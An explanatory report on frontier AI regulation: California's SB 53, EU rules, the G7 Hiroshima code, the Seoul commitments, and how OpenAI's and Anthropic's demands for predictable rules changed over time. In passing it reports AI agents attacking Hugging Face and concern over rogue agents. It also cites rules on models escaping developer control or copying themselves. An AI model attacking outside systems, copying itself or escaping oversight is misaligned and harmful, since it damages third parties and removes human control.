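# International Rules for Frontier AI and Developers' Demands for Predictable Regulation

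## What kinds of rule apply to frontier AI, and what makes a rule predictable?

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, do research and act as agents across many fields. A model at the frontier this year may fall behind it next year. Only a handful of firms have the computing power, expertise and money to build such models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper finds largely the same firms (Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI) advising officials wherever rules are drafted. American laws call a company that builds these models a developer, and EU law calls it a provider.

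Most of the rules address rare and very large harms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's rules use the broader term "systemic risk" and, as CSIS notes, also cover harms to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

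### Compute thresholds and safety frameworks

A law of this kind must specify which models it covers, but a model's danger is hard to measure before the model exists. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy, which a developer can estimate in advance. A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a computer performs. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25 FLOP, while California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10^26.

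Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a first training run. The model is then just under California's threshold but already over Europe's. The developer spends another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good answers. SB 53 counts later training together with the original run, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model legally becomes a frontier model in California.

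A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, at what level of risk it acts and what safeguards it then applies. The same developer's framework might, for example, provide for a trial in which people with no training in biology attempt the steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure. If they completed 10 per cent of the steps without the model and 30 per cent with it (these figures are invented), the company would hold the model back until it had added filters and tightened security around the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run a copy). The framework sets out how the developer will respond to a dangerous result, whereas the compute threshold determines whether the law applies to the developer at all.

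### Seven forms of rule

The instruments that touch frontier AI run from documents with no legal force to documents that courts enforce.

| Form | Example | Whom it addresses | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory report | Reports of a United Nations scientific panel on AI | Governments and the public, as readers | Nothing |
| Political declaration | Declarations of the AI summits held since 2023 | The governments that sign | Embarrassment |
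| Voluntary code | The G7's Hiroshima code for developers of advanced models | The companies that join | Damage to reputation |
| Technical standard | ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages its AI | Organisations that adopt it | Perhaps a lost certificate |
| Co-regulation | The EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | Companies that the law covers | Penalties for breaking the law, none for leaving the code |
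| Statute | SB 53 | Companies that the law covers | Penalties, usually through a regulator or a court |
| Treaty | The Council of Europe's convention on AI | The states that ratify it | A dispute between states |

Lawyers call the upper rows soft law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classifies only one of the international instruments as binding and the rest as soft law. Many of these instruments are not addressed to companies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that the AI recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, are addressed primarily to governments, although UNESCO's also offers ethical guidance to private firms.

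Soft law still helps companies anticipate legislation, because legislators borrow from it. The EU AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, and California's definition of an AI model closely follows the OECD's wording. Technical standards are voluntary until a statute refers to them, at which point rules written by a committee of engineers in effect become part of the law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) recommends this technique, known as incorporation by reference, as a way to bring different countries' rules closer together.

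Co-regulation makes that division of labour deliberate by having a statute set broad duties and a code written with industry supply the detail. The EU does this for frontier models. Such a code can look like an ordinary voluntary one, since a company may decline to join either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a voluntary code as part of a country's governance only if joining creates a formal presumption that the company complies with a legal duty already in force. This excludes codes that a government issues while it waits for future legislation.

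The treaty is at the bottom of the table because it binds states, and it may affect a developer less than a modest state law does. It normally affects a company only after a parliament passes a law, or a regulator uses existing powers, to carry it out. Before that, a state that has signed must usually ratify the treaty to be bound by it, and enough others must ratify it for it to enter into force. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories to its AI convention in June 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists an EU ratification dated 15 May 2026 but only signatures for Canada and Japan, which both signed in February 2025, so a developer in Tokyo can learn little from that entry about what it must do.

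### How a promise becomes enforceable

A voluntary promise can move down the table when a law makes it binding, even if its wording stays the same. This happened to safety frameworks in California. In the opening of SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law therefore requires a "large frontier developer", meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to write, publish and comply with a framework. If the company breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

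SB 53 legally binds a company to its own framework, but the company chooses what to promise. The law lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company sets its risk thresholds and how it protects unreleased model weights, but it does not set the thresholds itself. A California State Assembly committee observed that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards for developers' plans, and the enacted text is no stricter on that point. A company may also weaken its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because breaking a promise can cost money, developers are probably also somewhat tempted to promise less in the first place.

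Developers can also be liable for false statements. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and forbids large frontier developers to misstate how far they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Where no AI statute exists, general consumer law can have a similar effect. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce, and a company that advertises a safeguard it never built may violate it. But someone would have to argue that the statement misled consumers in a way that mattered to them, which would be hard to argue about a claim on bioweapons testing. A specific rule like California's removes the need to make that argument.

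### What lawyers mean by predictable

Legal scholars discuss predictability as legal certainty. Lifante-Vidal (2020), in *Is legal certainty a formal value?*, starts with a simple version of it, the ability that law gives people to foresee human actions and their consequences, including how institutions will respond. The EU's Court of Justice has held that legislation must enable people "to know precisely the extent of the obligations imposed on them", in a judgment quoted in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers. Maxeiner, in *Legal Certainty*, describes Americans as resigned to a high level of legal indeterminacy that Europeans do not accept.

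A rule that is clear to a specialist lawyer may be opaque to everyone else, and Lifante-Vidal adds that a rule can raise predictability for businesses while lowering it for workers or consumers. Frontier developers have little trouble finding and reading the law. *Legal Certainty and Principles of Proper Law Making* (Popelier, 2000) reports that European judges expect businesses to be informed professionals who follow the official gazette and the trade press, and companies of this size can afford the lawyers. Popelier also calls deregulation a "false answer" to uncertainty, a point that lobbying tends to blur. How much the state should interfere is a political question, separate from whether people can plan around the interference, and a severe rule may be perfectly predictable.

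Lifante-Vidal breaks predictability into what can be foreseen, by whom, and how far ahead. Six narrower tests are enough to assess predictability for a company that trains frontier models.

The first is *scope*, meaning whether a developer can tell if the rule covers it before it commits itself. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider each year whether the law's definitions still fit the technology and to recommend any changes. In doing so, the department must weigh how well a company can determine its status before it begins to train or deploy a model, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on scope, though the EU's version does slightly less well because officials may also designate models below the threshold as covered.

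*Content* is what the developer must do. It can be more or less precise, which Lifante-Vidal illustrates with criminal sentences. A law that sets a prison sentence without giving its length is less predictable than one that sets one to six years, and a range of four to six years is more predictable still. A requirement to "assess catastrophic risks" is closer to the law that gives no length.

On *timing*, the Venice Commission holds that legislators must give people a reasonable period between a law's publication and its entry into force, unless circumstances are exceptional. Popelier cites a case in which the European Community cut the guaranteed maximum amount for the tobacco harvest. The Court of Justice required the Community to consider that growers had to plant some varieties by the end of April, at considerable cost. A developer that has already paid for the computing for a long training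 run could make much the same complaint.

*Enforcement* covers who can act against a developer, what penalties they can impose and how much discretion they have. Officials need some discretion, but the Venice Commission considers unlimited discretion contrary to the rule of law and wants the extent of any discretion written down. SB 53 is fairly clear about enforcement against large developers, since it names one enforcer and caps each penalty.

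Most of the scholarship assumes a single legal order, so it helps least with the test of *consistency between jurisdictions*. *The role of the Venice Commission in establishing a clear legal framework* warns that even within the EU, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act and the regulation on political advertising overlap in ways that could fragment a company's obligations. The gap between the EU and California is easier to measure. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, found three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, around fifteen models carried the EU's heaviest duties but fell outside California's definition.

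The last factor is *durability*, meaning how long the rule is likely to stand and how it can be changed. The Venice Commission writes that stability "is not an end in itself", since law must adapt. Lifante-Vidal accordingly distinguishes the absence of change from continuity of principle. A worker thirty years from retirement does not need to know the exact pension, only that the principles behind it will hold. Predictability also depends on how a rule can be changed. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power and left the yearly recommendations in its place, so changing the definition now requires a new act. This gives developers more warning but makes the state slower to react.

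A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. If a legislature reset a compute threshold every January, developers would always know the current threshold but not the one that would apply when a model they were still planning reached the market.

In a less obvious case, the chapter of SB 53 that imposes a duty sets no penalty for breaching it. A developer with $300 million in revenue might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The scope is clear because the model is over the threshold. The content is also clear, since the company must publish a report when it releases the model, with seven items such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. But the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, and this company is too small to be one. Some other law may provide a penalty, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place.

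## What do frontier developers ask for when they ask for predictable regulation?

Developers usually ask for "certainty" or "consistency", and they use those words for at least five different requests. They want one rule instead of many, a rule that covers only the largest companies, testing with a known procedure and deadline, time to adjust, and freedom to choose their own safety methods. A legislature could grant any of these and refuse the rest.

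### Five separate requests

In a March 2025 submission, OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws, arguing that they risked "bogging down innovation" and weakening American leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025). The article counted more than 781 AI bills then pending in state legislatures. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote to the submission that only an act of Congress could bring it about, according to the National Law Review.

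Federal preemption can set a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling replaces state laws on the same matter, including stricter ones, while a floor leaves stricter state laws standing, so only a ceiling produces a single rule. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's co-sponsor Lori Trahan announced in November that a rewritten version would set a floor. Under that version, a company could still have to check what every state requires.

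The developers want the rules to cover themselves and few other companies. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) suggested covering companies with annual revenue of around $100 million, or with around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Anthropic's later *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer gave no figure, but wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the rules should bind "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and spare start-ups and researchers.

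The specific thresholds matter more than the sentiment developers share. For example, a company with $200 million in AI revenue and a $1.5 billion research budget might train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover the company, but SB 53 would not, because the model falls below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's wording leaves it unclear whether the company would be covered.

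The request for fixed testing procedures is more recent. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for Congress dated 2 June 2026, OpenAI accepts compulsory government testing before release but wants a statute to set the deadline. If the government missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under a hypothetical 45-day limit, the company could launch on day 46 even if the testers had finished only half their work. This would make launches very predictable to plan, but it is rather worrying for anyone relying on the test.

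Mistral, a French developer, asked most directly for more time. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the heads of dozens of other European companies signed an open letter asking the European Commission to pause key obligations of the AI Act for two years. The American developers tend to ask for duties to be phased in. OpenAI's blueprint would give government testers their new responsibilities gradually and make testing compulsory only once the testers had the staff and expertise to do it.

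The request for freedom to choose methods has come mainly from Anthropic. In a July 2025 paper, it argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because methods for evaluating models go out of date within months. It wanted the law to require developers to publish a safety framework but leave most of the content to them. Such a rule is about as predictable as possible for a developer, which writes the detail itself, but less so for a regulator or a rival trying to work out what the law demands of everyone. It is also hard to reconcile with the request for fixed tests, because a government that promises every developer the same repeatable test has to choose a method and keep to it for a while.

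### How the positions changed

OpenAI asked for far stricter regulation in 2023 than it did later. On 16 May 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence (quoted in Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*). According to The Washington Times (2023), the dangers he had in mind included tools that manipulate people or help them make bioweapons.

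A month later, OpenAI put the idea in writing to the Commerce Department. Its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models because they might pose significant risks to public safety. Developers could need a licence to create any model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. OpenAI compared this to licensing in air travel, drug manufacturing and banking, and suggested that also licensing the companies that supply computing power could help enforce the rules. It acknowledged that many design questions were still open.

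Such a licence would have given developers little certainty. Officials could refuse it before training began or revoke it afterwards, and there was no agreed way to show that a model was safe. But the comment already contained two of the later requests. OpenAI wanted governments to harmonise their expectations, and it thought the unusual scale of its computing resources was a promising basis for deciding who special rules should cover.

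California tested this support in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required safety plans and a shutdown capability for the largest models, and it would have let the state's Attorney General sue. OpenAI opposed it. Jason Kwon, then its chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author in August that rules on frontier safety belonged at the federal level. Anthropic had criticised the early text, but after amendments it judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

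By 2025 the focus of OpenAI's public case had shifted from danger to competition. Its March submission on preemption was one sign of this. In May Altman told senators that the country needed to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Fortune (2025) described the testimony as very different from his Senate appearance two years before.

That summer, by contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws being considered in Congress and called for a national transparency standard, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported. The Senate struck the freeze from its budget bill by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, and Anthropic published its transparency framework six days later.

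OpenAI later came to support state laws, endorsing SB 53 and, by June 2026, presenting the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a federal one. On 9 September 2026 Lehane called for mandatory national rules and wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. He cited the capabilities of the company's new model, Astra, early evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, and an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution". He also announced support for four California bills and acknowledged that the company had earlier declined to endorse some of them. Six days later OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal requirement for third-party audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

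Rising capability is a reasonable explanation for the change in 2026, but it does not explain why OpenAI asked for less control over models in 2025, when they were much stronger than in 2023. The company's stated reasons that year were innovation and American leadership. The politics had also changed, with a new administration hostile to regulation and hundreds of state bills on the way. Both probably influenced the company. Security incidents may also have affected its position in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* mentions growing concern about rogue AI agents after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lehane's post does not name that incident, but it proposes requiring developers to notify any organisation whose security their models breach.

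The mandatory testing in OpenAI's blueprint is also weaker than the licensing Altman proposed in 2023. His licensing agency could have stopped a model, while the blueprint requires developers to submit their models for testing but lets them release the models whatever the testers find. Lehane's September post goes somewhat further. He wants governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, but he doesn't say what power would enforce them.

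### OpenAI's blueprint and "reverse federalism"

In its June blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to write the requirements shared by the three state laws into federal law. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks and reports, report serious incidents, secure unreleased model weights and protect whistleblowers. The risks include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The largest developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI wants enforceable penalties and rejects any blanket exemption from liability for severe harm.

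Congress would then give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) permanent legal status, money, faster hiring and access to classified computing. CAISI, the government body that already tests frontier models by agreement with developers, would run the compulsory tests and recommend safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) noted that OpenAI's preference for CAISI, a civilian body, put it slightly at odds with the White House, which had just assigned risk evaluation to the National Security Agency.

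OpenAI calls its proposed legislative route "reverse federalism". States would pass laws that match on the essentials, together creating a national standard in practice. Congress would adopt that standard, add federal testing that no state could provide, and then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate in other areas, such as the protection of young people, electricity and AI education. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*, citing Politico, describes the plan more critically as a state-by-state lobbying effort.

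The company explained its impatience in July, when Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, objected to both "an undefined federal process" and a patchwork of state laws. The complaint about the federal process was that the government was already testing models for their hacking abilities while still writing the framework that would set the standards, timelines and procedures for those tests. Lehane called this understandable but concluded that developers needed "a consistent and repeatable approach". By then the government had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

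He complained that the states' extra provisions, often added to win votes, would confuse consumers, burden regulators and take engineers away from safety work. He named three essentials: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits.

Reverse federalism works only if the states try nearly the same thing, yet OpenAI also calls them "laboratories of democracy", an American phrase for their ability to try different things. Lehane wrote in September that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place", and when Illinois added audits to the model that California and New York had set, OpenAI welcomed them as a complement. But the company has stated no principle for telling useful additions from what Lehane calls "policy creep", so a state legislator cannot know beforehand how it will classify a new idea.

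The four California bills he endorsed that day show how loosely OpenAI applies the idea. One would set up a process for designating organisations to assess AI risks, another would regulate AI auditors, and a third would require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders. Most of the new duties in these three bills would fall on parties other than model developers. The fourth bill, on companion chatbots for children and teenagers, would impose age checks and audits on chatbot companies, but the blueprint leaves that area to the states.

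### The criticism that preemption would come too early

Khan (2026) annotated the blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in a paper that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan's main objection is that preemption could remove state law before the federal system can work. Congress can preempt state law in a single sentence, but the testing methods, definitions and qualified auditors that are supposed to replace it may take years to put in place. Preemption produces the promised certainty only if the federal rules are complete and operating on the day the state rules lapse.

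Khan finds the blueprint much more specific about preemption than about measurement. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop one later with the companies being examined. The blueprint never defines "severe risk", although evaluation duties and whistleblower protections depend on it. The term "critical safety incident" is just as open-ended. Khan points out that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Even the reach of preemption is uncertain, since courts might spend years deciding which state laws address "the same frontier safety risks" and which are ordinary consumer protection.

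Khan has a different concern about the testing deadline, which is that an overloaded CAISI would miss it and models would then be released untested. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A fixed extension would reduce predictability only slightly for developers, since they could plan for the longer period from the start.

Khan also questions the blueprint's call for "adaptive" institutions. A body that can rewrite binding requirements has discretion, and American administrative law normally requires it to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. The blueprint does not mention that process. Developers should want that process more than most groups do, because it would warn them of changes.

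OpenAI could fairly answer part of this by citing its blueprint, which would preempt state laws "with this comprehensive federal framework in place" and would have Congress build CAISI's capacity before giving it new work. But a framework could be "in place" when the president signs the law or when the first test runs, and those dates may be years apart. Lehane did not mention Khan's critique in his July or September post. His support in September for California's bill on designating assessors addresses one of the gaps, since he wrote that the state could help build the system while Congress failed to act. A statute could fix the sequence problem fairly easily, for instance by delaying preemption until CAISI certified that its methods were ready. The measurement problem is harder, and drafting can't solve it.

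### Anthropic's conditions

Anthropic's 2025 framework asked mainly for disclosure. The largest developers would publish a framework for managing severe risks and, for each model they deploy, a system card summarising its tests and safeguards. Lying about compliance would be illegal. The company expected the evidence from these disclosures to help governments decide whether they needed stronger rules. It also wanted to turn a voluntary practice into law because companies could otherwise withdraw their disclosures as models became more powerful.

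SB 53 closely matched what developers were asking for. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic said it had endorsed it because it required transparency while "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures" and exempted smaller companies. Anthropic still wanted a federal standard so that the rules would be consistent across the country.

Anthropic's compliance with SB 53 shows how that flexibility works. The company already had a voluntary safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy. For SB 53 it wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept the older policy as a statement of best practice that may go beyond the law or differ from it. Because the documents are separate, Anthropic can tell fairly precisely which promises carry SB 53's penalties and can revise the others as it likes. Outsiders have to read both documents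 and keep track of which promises are in each.

In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that transparency alone was no longer enough. It pointed to the pace of progress and to one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. It now wanted independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous releases. It also said Congress should not preempt state laws unless it passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal, and then only on the safety functions that the federal law covers. Rozen (2026) noted in the Reuters article *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* that this put the company at odds with President Trump's call for a law to supersede state rules.

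So Anthropic wants consistency but will wait for it. Waiting means a longer period with several state laws in force, which a company of its size can manage more easily than a newcomer.

### The other developers, and the open disagreements

Google has supported common standards but resisted some state rules. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded standards body in July 2026. In September, Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured fast-moving industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

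Microsoft's leaders have supported other people's proposals. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, praised Hassabis's plan. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, signed an open letter with Altman and Amodei that asked Congress for more safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*). The letter covers only one danger, so we can infer little from it about how Microsoft would like the rest of the system to look. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025 and complained that it created legal uncertainty. In July 2026, Axios had heard that Mark Zuckerberg was working on his own policy memo.

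xAI, Elon Musk's company, went to court. On 9 April 2026 it sued to block Colorado's AI Act. The federal Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and three days after that the court halted enforcement, according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. A lawsuit can free a company from a rule much faster than Congress can, but for a few months nobody in Colorado could have said what the law would be by the end of the year.

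The companies disagreed openly over a Massachusetts bill that would require developers to hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risk every four months. Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to a PYMNTS report based on an article in The Information. OpenAI's policy staff asked legislators to require annual audits instead, as Illinois does, and warned against "fragmented oversight". Because OpenAI objected to the schedule, Lehane could still write a few days later that the company supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Three assessments a year instead of one would be a real burden on developers. It would also create the kind of difference between states that reverse federalism is meant to prevent, which Anthropic was willing to accept for a stricter rule. Anthropic and OpenAI had already backed competing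 bills in Illinois, according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about who should make the final decision to release a model. OpenAI's blueprint leaves it to the developer, while Anthropic would let the government overrule the developer. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and preemption of state laws. On the same day, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic was sceptical, along with Democrats and AI safety groups, who feared that the talks would end with the industry regulating itself.

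## What do the voluntary international codes commit developers to?

Frontier developers already regulate themselves to some extent, under two voluntary international codes that governments announced. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large, rich democracies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct in October 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Hiroshima code covers far more subjects, but in the Seoul text developers promise not to release a model if they cannot reduce its risks enough, which is the promise in either code most likely to keep a product off the market.

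### The eleven actions of the Hiroshima code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to whoever builds the most advanced systems. Its eleven actions are, in short:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, partly through independent testing.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities and patterns of misuse after release.
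3. Publish the capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses of each significant new system.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other companies, governments and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for governing AI and managing its risks.
6. Protect models, including their weights, against intruders and disloyal staff.
7. Help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is feasible.
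8. Give priority to research on safety and security.
9. Give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The first action is the most specific. The G7 wanted developers to test whether their models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or hack into computers. It also wanted them to watch for models that copy themselves or train other models. But the code usually uses the verb "should" and softens many of the actions with phrases such as "as appropriate". For example, a developer that finds its new model can plan an attack on a power grid should apply "appropriate mitigation". In a general clause, the G7 also warns against systems that "pose substantial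 risks to safety, security and human rights", but it gives no measure of "substantial", so two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

The G7 meant the code as an interim measure for companies to follow while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and each country could apply it in its own way. Developers can learn from the code which subjects regulators care about, but not much about what any one regulator will require.

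### Reporting to the OECD

At the G7's request, the OECD built a questionnaire through which organisations describe how they apply the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code. It opened in February 2025 with 39 questions on seven themes. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on the first 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews with people who had designed or used the framework. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. These differences would have made it hard for a customer to compare how two developers test for the same danger.

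The OECD simplified the questionnaire in May 2026. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can at least count how many organisations report a given practice. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those described specific ways of identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. A regulator could not easily have got this information about common practice from the first round.

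As of 19 November 2026, the OECD's public list had 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft filed in both years. Neither Meta nor xAI is on the list. Amazon and Mistral were among the more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new questionnaire (OECD, 2026), but neither had a 2026 report on the list. They may still file, since the OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis. The increase in reports is a poor measure of participation by frontier AI developers, because the organisations filing in 2026 included the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, which had also filed in 2025.

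The OECD publishes the reports it receives and does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Filing a report does not certify that a company follows the code. A developer could file an inaccurate report and the OECD would publish it, although a reader who knew it was wrong might then embarrass the company. Companies do get some practical benefit, because they can reuse evidence they prepare for European law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80 per cent of the questions refer to matters the EU rules cover. Of those questions, 58 per cent aligned strongly or partially with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire.

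### The Seoul promise to stop

The Seoul commitments are much narrower, and they set a deadline. Nine of the sixteen original signatories listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Mistral from France, Cohere from Canada, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not original signatories. Later additions, including the chipmaker Nvidia, brought the total to 20.

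Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework must set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It must also explain how the company chose those thresholds and give examples. The company must decide in advance what it will do if a model's risk reaches a threshold. It may continue to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all.

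Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and its new model does so in testing. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds filters and limits access to vetted customers. Testers then try a hundred ways around the safeguards, and three work. The commitments don't specify whether three is too many. The developer sets the threshold, runs or arranges the tests and interprets the result, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

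The text provides for no penalty, no complaints body and no way of removing a signatory. A company that breaks its word risks its reputation and perhaps, if it has misled customers, a case under consumer law. An earlier pledge showed how weak this pressure can be. At the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access.

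### Have the signatories complied?

Publishing a framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, included twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. Of the original sixteen signatories, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were missing from the list, and xAI had published only a draft. The number was still twelve in December 2025. About 60 per cent of the 20 signatories, including nearly all the leading American developers, had therefore published a framework.

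*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure how fully each framework includes the commitments the researchers looked for, not whether the company keeps them. A company with good safety practices would therefore score badly if its framework included few of those commitments.

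Nuclear power is a harsh comparison for such a young industry, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural. Their "peer ceiling" is more telling. It is the score a company would get by copying the best practice among the twelve on each criterion, and it comes to 51 per cent, nearly three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore can't be blamed on immature science, because a competitor has already committed to the missing measure. The gap was widest in risk governance (who decides and who checks), which hardly depends on AI research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

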